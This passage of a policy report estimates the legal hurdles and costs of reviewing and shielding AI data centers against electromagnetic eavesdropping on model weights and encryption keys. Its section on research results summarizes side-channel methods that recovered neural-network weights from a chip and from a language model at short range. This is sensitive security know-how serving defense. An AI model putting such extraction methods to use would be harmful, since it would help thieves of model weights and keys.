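The constitutional objections apply more strongly to classification. Mark and Scher regard classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, which courts almost never allow. They also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. That would make a secrecy rule limited to weights easier to defend. A lab could also claim under the Fifth Amendment that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation.

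A law on building security would avoid most of the free-speech problem, because requiring filters on power lines doesn't stop anyone from publishing. It would raise a Fourth Amendment question instead, since the government generally needs a warrant or a recognized exception to inspect private business premises. Congress could provide for warrants in the statute.

Punishing a lab for missing a standard its engineers aren't allowed to read would be harder to justify. The law should therefore penalize labs for failing to carry out the reviewer's written, unclassified instructions, not for failing to meet the classified limits those instructions are based on.

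## What review and shielding would cost a lab

Following a reviewer's instructions could cost a lab almost nothing or a great deal, so it makes sense to price the review separately from that work. For a 100-megawatt AI site, we roughly estimate that the review would cost up to $1 million and that shielding every hall of AI chips would cost $23 million to $133 million. Opening the site a month late could cost about $70 million, so the timing of a review may matter more than its fee.

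### The price of a review

No agency appears to publish a fee for an emanation review. A government employee conducts or validates it, and under a cooperative research agreement the lab might not have to pay for that person's time. The lab would still have to prepare for the review. According to NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command, the site security manager for a new SCIF (a room for intelligence material) must produce a facility checklist, a construction security plan, a pre-construction checklist and a TEMPEST checklist. For a data center, similar paperwork would mean tracing every cable, pipe and duct that leaves the data halls.

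If three to five specialists spend four to twelve weeks on surveys, measurements and a report, at $10,000 per person per week, their work would cost $120,000 to $600,000. The lab's staff time and renting receivers might bring the total to $1 million. These inputs are guesses, but the low end is close to the $118,000 the Defense Department estimated for an independent CMMC assessment of a larger company.

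The reviewer also learns the site's layout and weak points, and a lab that distrusts the reviewing agency might mind that more than the fee.

### What a lab would have to build

DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a builder's guide to the rules for SCIFs, describes how a shielded room is usually built. The builder lines the walls with overlapping copper or aluminum foil, or with thin sheet metal, and seals the seams with conductive tape and caulk. Each door needs gaskets that keep the metal surface continuous when the door is closed. Pipes and ducts need non-conducting sections so they don't carry signals out, and air openings need metal tubes too narrow for radio waves to pass through. An independent firm then tests the room.

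DAVIS Construction gives a target of at least 40 decibels of signal reduction between 10 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. A 40-decibel shield cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10,000. In open space, that cuts the distance at which an antenna could pick up the signal by a factor of 100, for example from 100 meters to about 1 meter.

Power and cooling make a GPU hall harder to shield than an office. Every power line that enters the shield needs a filter, and at a 100-megawatt site those filters together have to carry 100 megawatts. That power turns into heat, which also has to leave through the shield. Liquid cooling probably helps, because a few water pipes are easier to treat than large air ducts. There seems to be no public price for filters on this scale, and their cost is the largest unknown in any estimate.

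Builders have shielded large buildings before. ETS-Lindgren (2025), a shielding manufacturer, describes a two-story facility of about 84,000 square feet with steel on all six sides, tested to a military standard for protection against electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. TEMPEST shielding is built in a similar way, though its purpose is to keep energy in rather than out.

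Filter rooms and double-door entrances would take up some floor space. The lost space probably matters little, because power supply limits most large AI sites more than floor area does.

### Published prices

Most published prices are for complete SCIFs, including alarms, soundproofing and security during construction as well as shielding. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) says that large ones cost around $500 per square foot and that small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gave a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot in early 2025.

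The Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the price of an ordinary office building, which was $252.40 per square foot in its example. The planner adds 100 percent of that price if the TEMPEST assessment calls for shielding, and 30 percent, mainly for soundproofing, if it doesn't. Shielding alone therefore adds about $177 per square foot in 2012 dollars.

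An older study, IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), priced a welded steel EMP shield for a new 12,000-square-foot military communications building at slightly over $1 million, or about $85 per square foot, including quality checks. Consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since then, which brings the figure to about $350 per square foot today. The 2012 figure comes to about the same if construction prices have doubled since 2012. The 1980 shield was designed to reduce signals by much more than 40 decibels, so a lighter TEMPEST lining might cost less.

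For data centers, the usual measure is cost per megawatt, and the figures differ mainly in what they include:

- JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* gives a global average of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025 and forecasts $11.3 million for 2026. These figures cover only the building with its power and cooling systems. Fitting it out for AI can add up to $25 million.
- CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, published in August 2026, reports a range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million in the United States and Canada from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. That covers everything on a new site, including land, except the AI chips.
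- CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives averages of $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding builds.
- Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 million per megawatt of server power. Of that, $30 million is computing hardware and $14 million is everything else, including land.

### A 100-megawatt site under three scopes

The example below uses Epoch AI's split because it is specific to frontier AI sites and its figure of $14 million per megawatt for everything except computers falls within the other ranges. A site with 100 megawatts of server power would cost $1.4 billion to build, or $4.4 billion with its computers.

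There is no good public figure for the floor area of an AI hall per megawatt, so we have to assume one. Facilities Dive reports a JLL prediction that the average rack will draw 45 kilowatts, which would give this site about 2,200 racks. At 30 to 60 square feet per rack, including aisles and cooling equipment, the halls would cover about 67,000 to 133,000 square feet. Racks for the newest AI chips draw much more than 45 kilowatts, which would reduce both the floor area and the cost.

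The low estimate for shielding the halls is the $350 per square foot derived above. The high estimate is $1,000 per square foot, the full cost of a complex SCIF, which leaves room for expensive filters and cooling work. The example assumes that the rooms holding encryption keys and stored weights cover 2,000 to 5,000 square feet and cost $500 to $1,500 per square foot to shield. The rate is higher because small rooms cost more per square foot.

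| Scope | Cost | Share of $1.4 billion construction | Share of $4.4 billion with computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | $0.1 million to $1 million | under 0.1% | under 0.03% |
| Shield key and weight storage rooms | $1 million to $7.5 million | 0.1% to 0.5% | under 0.2% |
| Shield every GPU hall | $23 million to $133 million | 1.7% to 9.5% | 0.5% to 3% |

The shielding costs exclude the review and any delay. As a check, *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, a page by the vendor Best EMP Solutions, quotes two published estimates for protecting facilities against electromagnetic attack, 3 to 4 percent and 5 to 10 percent of the cost of a new facility. Those percentages of $1.4 billion come to between $42 million and $140 million, close to the range for shielding every hall.

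Government procedure could raise these costs. In USACE's example of an unshielded SCIF in the United States, supervising the builders for security reasons cost $227 per square foot, more than the $202 of extra construction. A lab that shields its own building can decide how much of that supervision to buy, but probably not if it wants an agency to accredit the site.

The second and third scopes differ enough that a lab should ask the reviewer to consider them separately. CISA's 2019 guidelines on EMP similarly call for shielding racks, rooms or buildings as needed to protect critical equipment. Shielding individual racks is a fourth option, which the draft SL5 standard already requires, but a lot of power and coolant would have to pass through the shielding.

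Under most of the legal routes, the lab would pay these costs itself unless it negotiated a contract that let it bill the government for countermeasures.

### The cost of delay

Epoch AI also estimates that owning and running a large AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. At that rate, 100 megawatts costs $850 million a year, or about $71 million a month.

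If a finished site full of chips sits idle for a month while the lab waits for an inspector, the lab loses most of that $71 million. The lab saves some electricity, but the chips lose value whether or not they run. One idle month could therefore cost as much as shielding every hall. The loss is much smaller if the lab learns of the delay early enough to postpone buying the chips. But the estimate leaves out lost customers and the cost of falling behind a rival.

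SCIFs show how long approval can take. Plante Moran says accreditation usually takes 6 to 18 months, on top of planning and construction. At the rate above, a 6-month wait would cost an idle 100-megawatt site about $425 million, and an 18-month wait nearly $1.3 billion. A lab would be foolish to accept a term that kept its chips off until an agency finished its review. It could reasonably accept a design review before construction, followed by a short inspection of the installed filters and doors.

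Waiting for parts can also cause delay. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* warns that power filters and soundproof doors can take up to a year to arrive. But data centers already wait more than a year for some ordinary electrical equipment. CRE Daily reports lead times of 68 to 113 weeks for some transformers and 60 to 100 weeks for generators. If the review has already established which filters a lab needs, the lab can order them at the same time as its transformers and may lose no time.

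### Retrofit or new construction

IIT Research Institute estimated that shielding a finished building would cost about 1.5 times as much as shielding a new one if the builder removed and replaced the interior walls, and about twice as much if the walls stayed. At those ratios, shielding every hall in the 100-megawatt example after construction would cost roughly $35 million to $267 million.

The estimates that Best EMP Solutions quotes differ more. One source puts retrofitting at 10 to 20 percent of the total and the other at more than 30 percent, so the same work might cost three times as much or more by the second estimate. Neither estimate is specific to data centers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild to meet the new shielding rules, because the metal has to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors.

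None of these figures includes the computing time a lab would lose. To put steel under a working GPU hall, workers would have to disconnect and move the racks. If each hall had to close for three months, whether in turn or all at once, the lost capacity would cost about $213 million at Epoch AI's rate, which could easily exceed the price of the shielding.

The floor is the hardest part of the shielding to add later, so a lab that isn't sure it needs shielding could install a steel floor during construction and put off the walls. In IIT Research Institute's cheaper design, which used thin sheets fastened with pins, a welded floor added about $100,000 for 12,000 square feet in 1980. That is roughly $35 per square foot today, or $2 million to $5 million for the halls in the example. The full cost would be higher, because this figure covers only the difference between a welded floor and a pinned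 one, but it would still be a fairly cheap way to make shielding easier to add later.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. This is a stronger reason to review a site early than to shield it early, since the review might find that the site needs very little.

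### How long it would take to leak a model

The benefit of shielding depends on what an eavesdropper could collect without it. A model with a trillion parameters (weights) stored at 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes. Suppose an eavesdropper had a perfect leak that delivered a steady stream of correct bits with no noise or repetition:

| What leaks | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
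|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | about a quarter of a second | less than a thousandth of a second |
| A billion-parameter add-on to a model | about 185 days | about 4.4 hours |
| A trillion-parameter model | about 500 years | about 185 days |

At the lower rate, the lab would have replaced the model hundreds of times before a thief had a complete copy. Even at the higher rate, the thief would need to keep a receiver working near the site for half a year, and by then the model might be out of date. The thief would, however, finish copying a key before anyone noticed.

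This is a good reason to protect keys first. A lab that encrypts its stored weights can keep the master keys in a small shielded room for a few million dollars. A thief who stole a key would still have to get the encrypted file some other way, such as by hacking the network or stealing disks, but could then decrypt it. Keys are also a more familiar target. Horvath and colleagues note that researchers have already attacked AES, the standard encryption method, through signals picked up at a distance.

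The servers that run a model have to decrypt its weights, so some keys reach the GPU halls, where shielding the key room won't protect them. The lab could limit the damage from a leak by giving each server a short-lived key to only its own part of the model. If the lab knows a key has leaked, it can issue a new one in minutes, but replacing leaked weights requires training a new model.

The arithmetic also leaves out secrets much smaller than a model, for which the offices matter more than the GPU halls. A 1,000-word prompt is about 48,000 bits as plain text, so it would leak in under a minute at 1 kilobit per second. A hundred lines of code describing a new training method would take about half a minute. RAND has a separate framework for protecting such algorithmic insights and identifies 44 ways to attack them. IAPS points out that people can memorize an idea and repeat it aloud, but not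 terabytes of weights.

A thousand-fold increase in the leak rate is also possible. Thousands of chips run at once, and an attacker might separate the signals of several of them or tune receivers to many frequencies. A thousand independent leaks of 1 kilobit per second would add up to 1 megabit per second. The attacker may also need less than the whole model. If a company has adapted a public model by training a small set of extra weights, the attacker would need to steal only those.

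### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Experiments so far fall well short of a perfect leak, and distance matters a lot. Horvath and colleagues got their best results with a probe directly over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of the two-layer image-recognition network it was running.

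Their method compares the measured signal with the signal predicted for each possible value of a weight. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, and the researchers predicted the energy use of a whole group, whereas earlier work had considered a single thread. This cut the number of recordings needed from millions to a few hundred thousand at most. For one weight, they reduced the number to just over 10,000 by combining three moments in each recording when the chip used that weight. They also set most of the network's inputs to zero so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. They say that choosing inputs this way would not work against a language model.

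Shielding a room would do nothing against this attack, because the attacker is already inside and has physical access to the hardware. The relevant defenses are guards, locks and staff vetting.

In its long-range attack on a language model, the same team assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group. They tested one weight in each of three parts of the model, and the attack ranked the correct value first, fifth and twelfth. Results were better with the antenna at 25 centimeters and no glass than at 100 centimeters through glass, even with half as many recordings.

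Other information was much easier to get. The signal clearly showed how many words or word fragments the model generated, and that larger batches of requests took longer. Xiao and colleagues, working from farther away, recovered only the structure of neural networks. An eavesdropper outside a data center today would therefore be more likely to learn how a model is built or how busy it is than to copy it.

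The receiver in the language-model experiment captured a band 2 megahertz wide. According to Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, a band of that width can carry the faster leak, 1 megabit per second, only if the signal is at least about 40 percent as strong as the noise. The researchers had to average 500 recordings for each input to detect the weights, so their signal was presumably far weaker. A leak of 1 kilobit per second would need a signal only about one three-thousandth as strong as the noise, which seems much more plausible.

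These experiments are weak evidence about the server chips that labs use. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. It recommends public funding to harden the chips. If chipmakers could reduce the leakage cheaply, every site that used the chips would benefit, including rented ones where a lab can't alter the building.

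### The government's own experience of overspending

The US government has spent a lot of money on TEMPEST protection that it later judged unnecessary. *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated the Defense Department's TEMPEST costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody knew the exact total, and the report called for better evaluations of which countermeasures were required.

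The harshest criticism came from the Joint Security Commission, which examined security rules across the defense and intelligence agencies. Its *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* (1994) describes TEMPEST computers that normally cost twice as much as ordinary ones, and some sites that had two or three layers of protection without regard to cost or threat. At one aerospace company, two secret US programs each required protection from the other's emanations, which helped double the cost of a renovation from $1.5 million to $3 million.

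The commission cited a review that followed a 1991 report by the CIA's inspector general. The review suggested that agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting against a weakness that an adversary was very unlikely to exploit. Many agencies had begun to waive the countermeasures inside the United States, reasoning that a foreign government would not risk such an operation on territory it didn't control. The attack also required expertise, a position close to the target and a lot of time. The commission recommended using domestic TEMPEST countermeasures only in response to specific threat data and with the approval of the department or agency head.

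Much of this applies to AI labs. Time is an even bigger obstacle for an eavesdropper collecting a large model than for one collecting a typed document. The commission also found that most past losses of secrets involved insiders, and shielding doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk. A lab that shields every hall before it has secured its network and vetted its staff could repeat the government's mistake.

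But some agencies disagreed even then, arguing that TEMPEST procedures discouraged attacks and that better technology would make them easier. Radio receivers and computing have improved greatly since 1994, and a frontier model may be worth more to a foreign government than the contents of most classified offices. Policy has also moved back toward shielding, which the new SCIF rules require within the United States. The threat information behind that change is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has found a new danger or is becoming overcautious again.

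The commission thought it prudent to continue spot checks and to consider TEMPEST when assessing the risks of any site with specially protected information. For a lab, that supports paying for a review and making the expensive work depend on the result. But the commission's test requires threat data, so someone in government would have to apply it for an uncleared lab.

The commission also worried that CTTAs had no common standard for judging a site and would reach inconsistent decisions. If that is still true, two labs with similar buildings could face very different costs. A lab could ask the reviewer to explain any expensive requirement, as far as the reviewer can, and to consider a cheaper alternative.

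### Shielding a smaller building

A lab can also cut the cost by protecting fewer chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that run trained models at Security Level 5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. The critical components would be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that they work as intended. RAND says such sites could be built today with proven technology.

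The saving on shielding could be large. On the assumptions above, a 5-megawatt site would have about 110 racks in 3,300 to 6,700 square feet, and shielding it would cost roughly $1 million to $7 million. That is about the same as shielding the key and storage rooms of the 100-megawatt site, but shielding the smaller site would also protect the weights while the chips were using them. The lab would also have to pay for the separate building, guards and special hardware, which would probably cost far more than the shield.

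A small site would also be easier to review. The reviewer would have fewer cables and pipes to trace, and the lab could choose a location with plenty of controlled space around it. Because the software is fixed, the equipment might change less often than in a commercial hall, so a review could stay valid longer.

The same restrictions make the design unsuitable for most of a lab's business. They limit connections, make it hard for staff to get in to make changes, and keep the lab from updating the software freely. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Like the draft SL5 standard, the approach works best for a model the lab has decided not to release. Even then, the weights have to come from a training cluster, which is far too large for the small building.
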